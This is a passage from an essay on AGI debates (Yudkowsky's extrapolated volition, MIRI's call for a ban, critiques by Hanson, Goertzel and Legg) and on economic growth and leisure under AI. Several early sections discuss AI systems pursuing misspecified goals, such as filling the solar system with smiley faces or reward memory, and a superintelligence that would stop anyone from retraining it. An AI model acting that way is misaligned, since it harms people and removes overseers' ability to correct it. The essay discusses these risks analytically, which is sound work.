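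Under this proposal, people would decide little. Programmers would write the procedure, but in *What I Think, If Not Why* Yudkowsky insisted that they must not put their own values into it. Everyone else would contribute their wishes, which the AI would work out from a model of their minds, and nobody would vote on whether that model was right. The AI would leave open the questions that humanity has not settled yet, so people would keep some decisions.

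*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders about an abstract mathematical game. What people want depends heavily on their society and what they know, so giving someone thousands of years of extra knowledge might replace their wishes instead of clarifying them. Yudkowsky had seen this problem. His example, Fred, was also a hunter-gatherer, and he asked whether today's Fred would recognise his educated future selves. But he gave no way to calculate how much change was too much, and he described his measures as ad hoc.

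He thought choosing the wish was easier than giving an AI any goal that matched what its designers intended. An AI rewarded by people pressing a button when it pleased them might fill the solar system with computer memory to record ever-larger rewards. One trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", doubted that anyone could solve these problems in advance. In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he argued that people who worked on friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the work to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, and so thought a cautious group was unlikely to be first. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness could not be added later as a module, because doing the right thing "is the AI". Legg then pointed out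 that the institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Other groups did get ahead, including DeepMind, which Legg co-founded two years later.

### From specifying goals to a ban

In 2008 Yudkowsky still hoped to build a friendly superintelligence and doubted that governments could do anything sensible about the problem. He later came to believe that nobody would learn to align a superintelligence before somebody built one. For the same reason, the institute, by then renamed MIRI, announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Experience played a much larger part in this change than in 2002, because years of work at MIRI had not produced a method of alignment while other laboratories' systems were improving quickly.

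Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that engineers train a modern AI and get whatever goals the training produces, rather than writing the goals themselves, as the 2004 proposal more or less required. The goals that training produces are very unlikely to include keeping people alive. They therefore want governments to ban the development of superintelligence through an international agreement, which would have to cover the countries where Yudkowsky once planned to move his project.

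This is a much stronger claim than the institute used to make. In an earlier paper for the institute, Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that the outcome could be disastrous if an AI became too powerful to stop and had goals different from ours. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), accepts a significant chance of extinction but not near-certainty. He thinks designers might make a superintelligence humble and cautious, or that such machines might be our worthy descendants. The second view is close to what Yudkowsky himself believed in 1999.

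Some critics have fully revived Yudkowsky's old premise. *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"* argues that repeated self-improvement necessarily leads to "Superwisdom", not to a machine that seeks human extinction. His question from 2008 also applies here. A machine that judges each new version of itself by its present goals has no obvious reason to prefer a wiser version with different goals.

Yudkowsky's forecasting record is a better reason for doubt. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay from 2022, argues that he has made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. Its author later said they would drop the claim about how far people should defer to him, or defend it better. The nanotechnological war behind the 2010 deadline did not happen. His record is a good reason not to take his probability of disaster on trust, but it doesn't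 affect his argument about goals.

### Hanson and Goertzel

Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky in a 2008 debate over whether one project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson imagined an investor considering "UberTool", a company that would secretly use its tools to improve those same tools until it could take over the economy. He thought the investor should be very sceptical, because useful innovations are usually small, numerous and spread across many firms. He had not changed his mind by 2014. The wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes him as saying that "intelligence" just means an ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. If so, there may be no single thing a program could improve to get better at everything.

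Hanson has been right so far about concentration. AI now does a growing share of the research that produces better AI, as Yudkowsky expected, but several large companies are using it this way at about the same time. None of them resembles a small team with a rented supercomputer. This makes the sudden takeover in the 1999 plan less likely, but it does not make the systems' goals any safer. Many AI systems with the wrong goals could still slowly push people aside.

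In 2010 Ben Goertzel published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". He complained that the institute had never set out its argument that disaster was nearly certain in a form that others could check. He accepted that a mind picked at random would probably be dangerous, but argued that engineers do not pick minds at random. He also expected a useful theory of safe AGI to come from experiments with early, weaker systems.

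Readers of the essay argued about whether a superintelligence would have any use for people. One thought it would gain more from cooperating with us indefinitely than from destroying us. Another compared us to *E. coli* bacteria, which we can grow whenever we want, and suggested that a godlike AI could make new humans. The comparison is a good argument against relying on trade to keep people safe, but it doesn't address Goertzel's point that builders might give an AI goals that would make it care about people anyway. Finding out whether they can requires looking at trained systems.

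### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Yudkowsky had argued with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard about how to train AI. Hibbard wanted to teach AI to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and to make that happiness its goal. Yudkowsky thought such an AI might end up making tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In a reply quoted in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard wrote that the AI would recognise expressions more accurately than people do and would not be fooled by such pictures. Yudkowsky worried that, because many rules fit the same training examples, the AI might learn one its trainers did not intend.

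Hibbard was right that machines could learn to recognize human happiness. Today's language models can easily tell a happy person from a drawing of a smile, and they can usually explain why nobody who asks for happiness wants a solar system full of drawings. They learned this from ordinary text, before anyone had built a superintelligence. Critics argue that human values are much easier to teach than Yudkowsky expected.

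He replies that he never doubted that a very intelligent AI would know what people want, and that the difficulty is making it care. His favourite comparison is with evolution, which selected people for leaving as many descendants as possible. People understand this but still use contraception.

His older writing largely supports him. In 2004 he worried about the goals an AI might acquire from training on smiles, and he relied on the AI itself to work out people's wishes. But in 2001 he had answered the Riemann story by saying that an AI with a full understanding of human judgement might need no compromises in its design. That understanding once looked like a large part of the problem, and developers can now use it in training. They can test whether it makes a model behave well in situations the training did not cover.

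Goertzel and Legg had a point about working with real systems, since nobody could have run such a test in 2004. But even a good result would be weak evidence about a superintelligence. Developers can retrain a model that fails a test, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry about one that would no longer let anybody retrain it.

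## Economic growth: from monthly doubling to bottlenecks

Robin Hanson doubted that one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, but in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2008) he suggested that the output of the whole world economy could one day double every week to every month. This would require machines that do most mental tasks as well as people do and are cheap to copy, but not an intelligence explosion. Many economists have since agreed that such machines could in theory make growth explode. They disagree about how much work would be left to people, and how far that work would limit growth.

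### Hanson's inference from two revolutions

Hanson divided economic history into eras of steady growth. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. In the industrial era, world output came to double about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as under farming. Each transition between eras took much less time than one doubling in the previous era. Hanson reasoned that if another such transition occurs, growth should speed up by a factor of 60 to 250.

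An economy that doubles every 15 years grows about 4.7% a year, while one that doubled every month would multiply its output 4,096 times in a year. But Hanson's own figures imply slower growth than he printed. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. His printed figures of a month and a week require starting from an industrial economy that doubles every five years, and the world economy has never grown that fast. Even at the corrected rates, output would multiply by 16 in a year if it doubled every three months, and by about 100,000 if it doubled about every three weeks.

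The larger problem is that Hanson had only two past accelerations to work from, and the evidence for the earlier one is rough estimates of prehistoric populations. He could get to four by adding the growth of animal brains and of the early universe, but he called these very speculative. Two accelerations are a good reason not to dismiss a third, but a poor guide to its size or date. Hanson noted that the earlier human eras had lasted seven and nine doublings and that the industrial era had already lasted ten, so the next change might be overdue. A comparison with the era of brain growth instead gave a date of about 2075.

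Hanson wrote on his blog that the printed article opened "a bit too boldly". In his last draft he had written that such a break may come, but the magazine printed that he expected one. He returned to the idea in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy of copied minds that doubles in about a month.

### The rising water

Hanson thought only machine labour could cause such a jump. He argued that repeatedly improving one part of any complicated system brings smaller and smaller gains for the whole. Even radical nanotechnology would do little for growth, he thought, because it would only make manufacturing cheaper, and manufacturing was less than a tenth of the American economy. Human time, however, goes into everything, and about two-thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages.

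Hanson pictured tasks as a landscape, with the ones people do best on high ground and the ones machines do best under the sea. The water rises as machines get cheaper or smarter. Losing the flooded tasks to machines pushes people's wages down, but the tasks still on dry land become more valuable, which pushes wages up. When machines began to assemble cars in the 1920s, car designers earned more and saddle makers earned less. The gains had usually been larger than the losses, but Hanson thought this could change if the water reached a wide plateau, where a small further rise would flood a vast number of jobs. He expected that to happen when someone could copy a human brain in software, because the copy would be about as good as a person at most tasks.

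Growth would then accelerate for several reasons. Companies can build machine workers much faster than families and schools can raise human ones, and Hanson thought this alone might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would start to fall as quickly as the cost of computing. A bigger computer industry would also improve computers faster.

If people kept some jobs, perhaps because the rich like human servants and entertainers, wages for those jobs could rise. If machines took every job, wages would fall so far that most people could not live on them. Owners of land and of businesses that make or run machines would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. Hanson thought that even a small part of this wealth would let humans live comfortably. Others expected AGI to bring a similar life of leisure, but in Hanson's account it depends on owning property. Someone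 who owned nothing when wages collapsed would have to rely on gifts or on the state.

### What one human bottleneck does

A bottleneck is a step that nobody can speed up, so it limits the whole process. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a paper first circulated in 2017. They argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. As machines make some things almost free, people spend a growing share of their income on everything else.

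Suppose that half of all tasks stay human. Let *A* be the amount of work that machines do on their half and *L* the amount that people do on theirs, and let output be

1 / (0.5/*A* + 0.5/*L*).

When *A* and *L* are both 1, output is 1. If *A* rises to 10 and *L* stays at 1, output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. If *A* becomes infinite, the first term falls to zero and output is 2. The same limit applies to a journey where you drive half the distance and walk the other half. If the car starts out at walking pace, making it faster can at most halve the travel time.

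The result is completely different if customers will readily take more of the machine half of tasks in place of the human half. The last column of this table makes that assumption. The human half still exists, but output is 0.5*A* + 0.5*L*.

| Machine work (*A*) | Half of tasks stay human | A tenth stay human | None stay human | Half stay human but are easy to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
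| 10 | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 9.2 | 100 | 50.5 |
| Infinite | 2 | 10 | No limit | No limit |

Even in the first column, the ceiling limits how large the economy can get, and the economy may approach it quickly. Output that doubled in five years would grow by nearly 15% a year before levelling off. The ceiling is also higher if people can change jobs. If everyone the machines replaced moved to the human half and doubled *L*, output could rise fourfold. A bottleneck is therefore a much stronger argument against endless explosive growth than against a few years of double-digit growth.

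Machines can also keep taking over tasks. With unlimited machine work, output in the formula is 1 divided by the share of tasks left to people, so cutting that share from a half to a quarter doubles output. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks every year, output grows by about 2% a year. Aghion and his co-authors showed that steady automation can produce steady growth in this way, which may be why two centuries of new machines have not led to explosive growth.

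Workers earn more when their work is the bottleneck. In the example with *A* at 10, a competitive market would pay about 91% of income to the human half, compared with 50% at the start. If machines can easily replace people, income should shift towards the owners of capital instead. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, looked for evidence of this shift in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015. If a singularity were close, capital's share of income should be climbing towards 100% and productivity growth should be speeding up. He checked several such signs, found most of them missing, and concluded that the singularity was not near.

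### Models without a human bottleneck

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson concluded that growth of 30% a year was plausible this century but far from certain. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. He argued that AI could restore it, because its owners can spend extra output on more AI workers, which can produce more ideas.

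Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, turned Hanson's landscape into a formal model. They ranked tasks by how much computation a machine needs for them, and assumed that the difficulty of the hardest task machines can do grows exponentially. The outcome then depends on how the difficult tasks are distributed. If there are always enough harder tasks, people always have work and wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, machines eventually reach it and achieve AGI, which Korinek and Suh define as AI that can perform every task humans can.

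In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period, and output and wages grow about as they have over the past century. Two other scenarios reach full automation in 20 years and in five. Growth is then about ten times faster, particularly in the five-year case, and wages collapse. Wages can collapse even before machines can do everything, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks until labour is no longer scarce. In a fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over many jobs but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages fall at first, then recover once enough capital has built up to make workers scarce again.

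Once machines replace people in production, something else may limit growth. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed supply of something like minerals to their model, growth eventually stopped and wages still collapsed. When they also let machines automate innovation, output could take off and wages could rise as a result. They also considered jobs that society reserves for people, such as judge and priest. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything.

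*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reached a different result for wages. Restrepo assumed that a finite amount of computation can replace any kind of human work and that the supply of computation grows without limit. He called work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and suggested food, energy, science and security as examples. He called the rest accessory work, which may include crafts, fine dining and religious services. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the accessory work, mainly because there are already more than enough people to do it. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power.

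In this model, a worker earns at most what it would cost to replace them with computers. Wages stop growing but stay above zero, while labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. Hanson was gloomier about wages because he expected machine workers to keep getting cheaper, whereas Restrepo assumed that the amount of computation needed to replace a worker eventually stops falling. Restrepo also found no singularity, even when AI does the science.

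His results describe a distant limit. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. By those figures, all the world's computers together match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The limit could come much sooner if AI needs far less computation than a brain to do the same job, as it already does for arithmetic.

Most of these models treat thinking and physical work alike. Kording and Marinescu (2025) model them separately in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. In their model, AI can take over any task that a person could do remotely, while robots improve much more slowly. Making dinner, for example, takes physical work as well as a recipe, and they know of no recipe that makes food dramatically more enjoyable. If physical production stays fixed, each increase in intelligence helps less than the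 last, as the first column of the table shows. If virtual products can replace physical ones, the gains continue.

Kording comes from AI research and Marinescu from economics, and they offer the model as an explanation of why the two fields disagree. Economists can get modest growth by assuming that production needs both intelligence and physical work, while AI researchers can get a singularity by assuming that one can replace the other. Nobody has measured which assumption is right, and Kording and Marinescu borrowed their main estimate from studies of labour and capital in manufacturing. The ceiling in their model also rises whenever companies build more machines, and AI may help design and run the factories that make them.

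### How much weaker AI could add

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to productivity within ten years, long before it could do everything. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that companies would profitably hand to AI, which he put at about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14%. This gives a total factor productivity gain of only about 0.66% over the whole decade.

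As MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year, but their middle estimate was about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's. They assumed that AI would affect more tasks and save more on each. Acemoglu based his estimate of the savings on experiments with early chatbots and left out any effect on science. His overall estimate was reasonable for the AI of 2023 spreading slowly, but AI has become far more capable since then.

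Managers now expect more than he did. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, they expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. But nine in ten said it had made no difference to productivity over the previous three years, and those who used AI used it for about an hour and a half a week.

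### American growth in 2025 and 2026

The American economy grew 2.4% in 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). In 2026, it grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), then 2.2% in the second and 4.3% in the third, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Quarterly growth varies widely, though. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the last. Even 4.3% is slower than the 4.7% that Hanson took as the world's ordinary pace.

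AI can raise these figures in two ways that are easy to confuse. Building a data centre adds to output while the construction lasts, even if the computers turn out not to be useful. AI can also raise productivity, so that people and machines produce more per hour of work. The forecasts of explosive growth are about this second effect.

Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reported that investment in computers and related equipment grew by 37.4% in the third quarter on the first estimate, and spending on software by 9.6%. But American companies buy most of that equipment abroad. Statisticians count an imported chip as investment and then subtract it as an import, so buying it adds nothing to American output. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter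 growth as imports of computers and chips took away.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the AI boom's effect on the American economy. America was spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of output, on data centres and their equipment. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of output above its earlier trend, and about one percentage point of that went on imports. Furman concluded that after more than two years, the building had made the economy only about 0.3% larger than it would otherwise have been. Including the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brought the effect to 0.6%. He warned that this was only one of several possible models. Meanwhile, other private investment had fallen from 16.8% of output in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

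Productivity is harder to interpret. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. The first estimate, reported a month earlier in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), was 1.3 percentage points lower. Over the year to that quarter, productivity rose by 2.4%, compared with an average of 2.2% a year since 1947.

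Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the twelve years before. AI is probably not the main reason. Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most of the improvement came before generative AI had spread and that AI's effect still looked small, though they thought large effects were likely later. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, too early to include the strong third quarter. Furman saw signs of a gain from AI "if you squint", but called them debatable.

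BLS put workers' share of output at 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since its records began in 1947. This is one of the signs Nordhaus looked for, and one would expect it if machines were replacing people instead of being held up by tasks that still need people. It is weak evidence about AI in particular, though, because the share had been falling since around 2000, long before generative AI.

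### Musk's forecast

In a post that FAI quoted on 8 January 2026, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote that "double-digit economic growth is coming within 12 to 18 months". He added that triple-digit growth was possible within about five years. The 12 months end by early January 2027 and the 18 months by early July. The forecast has not failed yet, but growth in the best quarter so far was 4.3%, less than half of the 10% it requires.

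Musk did not say whether he meant a full year of such growth. On the most generous reading, a single quarter at an annual rate of 10% would count, meaning output rises by about 2.4% in three months. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to American growth since late 2020 and found that even one such quarter would fall well outside the model's 99% range. It would be strong evidence of something new, unless it followed a slump, after which growth is often very fast for a while. A quarter at 5% would be weak evidence, since American growth occasionally reaches that rate anyway.

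### What economists expect

Macroeconomists surveyed at the end of November 2026 expected growth to continue, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). The most common answer was that the next recession would start in 2029 or later, and they considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause. In the short run, these economists were more worried about the end of the AI building boom than about explosive growth.

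Economists are more hopeful about the next ten years. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 Financial Times survey, 54% of 94 economists expected AI to bring significant gains in growth and productivity to many or nearly all of the G20 economies within a decade. "Significant" could mean half a percentage point a year, though, which would be valuable to a government but far less than Hanson predicted.

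The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts and other groups, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for 2050 was 3.5%, and they thought there was an 80% chance that growth would be between 1% and 7%. The AI experts' forecast for the same scenario was 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

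The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth in 2050 is hard to reconcile with the growth models. In this scenario, few tasks still require people, and robots have removed much of the physical bottleneck. Under those conditions, Korinek and Suh's model gives growth several times faster. The economists' reasons were mostly about delay. Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, power stations and factories take years to build, and no developed country has kept up double-digit growth. These are good reasons to expect little change by 2030, but much weaker reasons to expect 3.5% growth in 2050, twenty years after the robots arrive.

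In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) try to explain the gap. They accept that AI's abilities are already exploding, and show that a textbook growth model with harmless-looking numbers can produce explosive growth. But that result requires companies to automate the whole economy quickly, and people to keep spending on what machines make instead of shifting to human services or scarce goods such as land. It also requires that someone can buy all the output, that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of it, and that AI speeds up research dramatically. Moll and Imas think at least some of these conditions will fail. They consider 4% to 5% a year a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and point out that this would already be massive, since an economy growing 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years.

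Economists at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, have published scenarios that cover both possibilities. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*). In the extreme one, growth reaches 15% a year (i-SCOOP, *How AI could shape economic growth in 2030 according to Anthropic*). Growth that fast would probably require recursive self-improvement and extraordinarily fast adoption. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the paper, had helped develop the bottleneck argument. The extreme scenario is compatible with that argument because AI does nearly all knowledge work in it and creates almost no new tasks for people.

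Moll and Imas have bet money that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than the claim in their essay that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely for the next 10 to 15 years. Growth of 12% in 2032, for example, would not lose them the bet.

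## Leisure: from the fifteen-hour week to measured working hours

Even growth of a little over 2% a year makes people eight times richer in a century. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes thought this would be enough to end the struggle for a living, and suggested that people might then work fifteen hours a week. Advocates of AGI later expected intelligent machines to bring the same freedom sooner and more completely. Average incomes have grown about as Keynes predicted, but the working week stopped shrinking long ago, and AI has not yet shortened it.

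### Keynes's fifteen hours

Keynes predicted that by 2030 the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher, if there were no major wars or large rise in population. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because they want to be better off than their neighbours. He conceded that people might never satisfy their relative needs, because the standard keeps rising. But he thought rich countries would soon satisfy the absolute ones, and that people would then prefer to spend their energy on things other than earning money.

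In Keynes's essay, the fifteen-hour week is closer to a remedy for people's difficulty in adjusting to leisure than to a forecast of how much labour the economy would need, though it is often quoted as a forecast. Keynes thought most people were so used to work that they would need a little of it to be content. He proposed sharing out whatever work was left in three-hour shifts, which he wrote "may put off the problem for a great while".

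Keynes dreaded leisure because people would have to work out what to do all day, and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown. He saw the rich of his own time as the first to face this problem, and judged that most of those with an independent income but no "associations or duties or ties" had failed disastrously. He also warned of "technological unemployment", which happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought this would be temporary, because he assumed that everyone would eventually share in the reduced hours and that wages would be high enough to live on.

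### Why the working week stopped shrinking

In *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, Friedman (2015) compared the essay with American data. Output per person was on course for the full eightfold rise. The average full-time week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, but then it stopped falling. In 2012 it was 38.5 hours, the same as in 1980.

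The working week would not have reached fifteen hours by 2030 even if it had kept shortening at its earlier pace. It fell by 22 hours in the century before Keynes wrote. Another fall of 22 hours would have brought it to 25 hours by 2030, and the same percentage fall would have brought it to 32.

One possible reason the working week stopped shrinking is that work became more pleasant. In 1870 nearly half of American workers were farmers or farm labourers, and now about 1% are. People may mind a long day less in an office than on a farm. But as Friedman points out, Americans had been leaving farms and dangerous factories for decades before the 1970s, and the working week kept shrinking throughout.

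He puts most of the blame on inequality, which fits the dates much better. Median family income grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3% a year from then until 2012. At the later rate, a family's income would be only 1.3 times as high after a century. Most people didn't take the leisure Keynes predicted because they never received the income that was supposed to pay for it.

Friedman adds that people get used to what they have, compare themselves with others, and have to buy some things because everyone else has bought them. Fewer than half of American households had a telephone in 1930, and a family could manage well without one, but today that family would be cut off. Similarly, a car changes from a luxury to a necessity when planners build a city for people who own cars.

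Inequality can't be the whole explanation, because the families at the top got much more than Keynes promised and did not cut their work to fifteen hours a week either. A pay rise has two opposite effects on working time. People can afford more time off, but each hour off also costs them more in lost pay. Taking four hours off costs $80 for someone who earns $20 an hour and $800 for someone who earns $200. Keynes's forecast holds only if the first effect is much larger than the second.

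This matters for AGI because people receive income from owning machines, or from a government that taxes the machines, whether or not they work. Such income makes people richer without increasing the wages they lose by taking time off. Widespread leisure is therefore more plausible if machines produce the income than if wages keep rising, provided that ordinary people receive some of that income.

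The economist James Meade, whom Friedman discusses, doubted in 1965 that a reduction in work would be shared evenly. Suppose ten people work 40 hours each and a new machine halves the labour required. All ten could work 20 hours, or five could work 40 while the other five have no work. Average hours are the same in both cases. Meade expected something like the second. Automated industries would employ a small part of the population, wages would fall, and everyone else would compete to be butlers and kitchen maids for the people who owned the machines.

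### Retirement from birth

Some AGI advocates wanted to eliminate even a fifteen-hour week. Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist who had argued with Yudkowsky about teaching AI to recognise smiles, expected machines to outcompete people for every job within about 75 years. In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard (2008) wrote that this would free people from commuting to the jobs that fill most of their days. They would spend the time with family and friends, and with artificial minds that told funnier jokes, made better films and loved them better than any ordinary human could.

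Hibbard also explained how people might pay for it. The trustees of Social Security, the American state pension, expected productivity growth to slow to 1.7% a year and the pension fund to run out by 2042. One proposed remedy was to raise the retirement age, but the roboticist Hans Moravec had suggested gradually lowering it to birth. If machines did all the work, output per human worker would become practically infinite and everyone could live on a pension. Hibbard thought this would require sharing the wealth internationally. He was relying on politics to give people an income, whereas Robin Hanson, who also expected wages to collapse, relied on people owning property.

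Hibbard (2015) gave more detail in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. In the future he considered most likely, he expected most people to devote themselves to family, sport, games and art. They would also be "spectators to and beneficiaries of" scientific discovery. He called this "really great bread and circuses". He expected television and video games to get better, but "the deepest form of entertainment" would be the progress of science, as AI scientists raced to find out why the universe exists.

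Hibbard states the spectator role about as plainly as anyone has, but it is hard to see how ordinary people would enjoy the science. He also expected the most intelligent minds to talk in languages that ordinary people could never learn, which would leave ordinary people with no say in the future. Football fans can follow a match they could never play in because they know the rules and can see the ball. People would have very little to watch in a proof that takes a lifetime to read and is written in a language they can't learn. Hibbard did expect that technology could make everybody more intelligent, but people who could follow the research might well want to join in.

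### Problems to solve

Yudkowsky wanted people to keep solving problems themselves. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), he considered the worry that people who lived for a million years and kept getting more intelligent would run out of interesting things to do. Working out how to solve a Rubik's Cube is fun, but solving the hundredth scrambled cube is much less fun. More intelligent minds should get bored faster, because they notice sooner that two problems are really the same.

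Yudkowsky answered that greater intelligence also opens up new problems. People quickly tire of puzzles that could occupy an ape for years, but they can also work on mathematics and chess, which no ape can recognise as problems. If every step up in intelligence adds more problems than it makes dull, someone who keeps growing more intelligent will never run out of them. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no mathematical version of this argument. His evidence was the single step from apes to humans, which doesn't show whether the pattern goes on forever.

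Yudkowsky also wanted people to care about the problems. He thought directly stimulating the brain's pleasure centre would be the least enlightened way to achieve this. Instead, engineers could adjust people's emotions so that each stage of a difficult problem felt satisfying, just as people enjoy chewing a meal as well as having eaten it. He himself raised the objection that a built-in passion for puzzles is arbitrary, and replied that our passion for fat is just as arbitrary and much more repetitive, as when people eat one Pringle after another. That is a fair answer to anyone who prefers our present appetites, but he accepted that the passion for puzzles would still be arbitrary.

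The presence of a superintelligence is a more serious difficulty, because it could solve any of these problems before a person had finished reading them. Yudkowsky returned to this difficulty in the essays that replaced his note, a series he completed in January 2009. In one of them, "Amputation of Destiny", he criticised Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machine Minds run everything and the humans are minor characters in their own civilisation. He preferred an AI that would set fair background rules and otherwise leave people to run their own lives.

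Having AI leave problems for people to solve would work well for puzzles. It is much harder to defend in medicine, because if an AI left a cure for a human researcher to discover, patients would die in the meantime. People could keep the problems that hurt nobody while they remain unsolved, which are mostly games.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom, who had spoken about extinction at the first Singularity Summit, distinguished two ways in which people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, and people spend their days on the things they now do in the evenings and at weekends. Most earlier writing about leisure, including Keynes's, considered only this kind. Deep redundancy extends to leisure itself, because much of what people do in their free time is also a means to something else. They exercise to stay healthy, study to learn, and clean to have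 a tidy house. If a pill kept them fit, a brain implant taught them French and a robot tidied better than they did, they would have no practical reason to do these things themselves.

Bostrom answered the objection that such a life would be pointless by arguing that much of what makes life good is not a means to anything. Pleasure, beauty and the activities people value for their own sake would remain. People could also give themselves purposes. For example, a golfer who wants to play a good round has to do more than get the ball into the hole, and no machine can play the round for them. Bostrom's examples involving other people are better, because purposes people invent for themselves may sound like pretending. If your friend wants a song that you wrote yourself, a better song by a machine is no substitute, so your effort really is necessary.

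Keynes would probably have agreed, since he blamed the failure of the idle rich partly on their lack of ties and duties. The reply is weaker for lonely people, who could still take up golf but would have no one waiting for a song from them.

### What happens to people who stop working

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom could observe a society without work, but researchers have studied people who lost their jobs or retired. Balwit (2024) reviewed some of their results in *My last three years of work*, an essay whose title later changed from three years to five. Balwit, then the 25-year-old chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI might end employment as we know it by about 2027. Balwit assumed that governments would replace people's lost incomes and considered whether people would be happy without work.

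Unemployed people are in worse health than people with jobs, but sick people are also more likely to lose their jobs. The collapse of the Spanish building industry helped researchers isolate the effect of unemployment, because it put healthy and unhealthy builders out of work alike. Unemployment made people about 15% more likely to report poor health and about a third more likely to report a mental disorder. It also made them poorer, so these estimates combine the effects of losing work and losing money.

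Canadians whose employers temporarily laid them off in April 2020, at the start of the pandemic, were less distressed than those who kept working. Many described the layoff as a forced vacation. They had government support, and so many others were in the same position that there was little shame in it. Balwit found this promising for a world in which AI takes everyone's job. But the difference in distress had disappeared by May, and these workers expected to return to their jobs.

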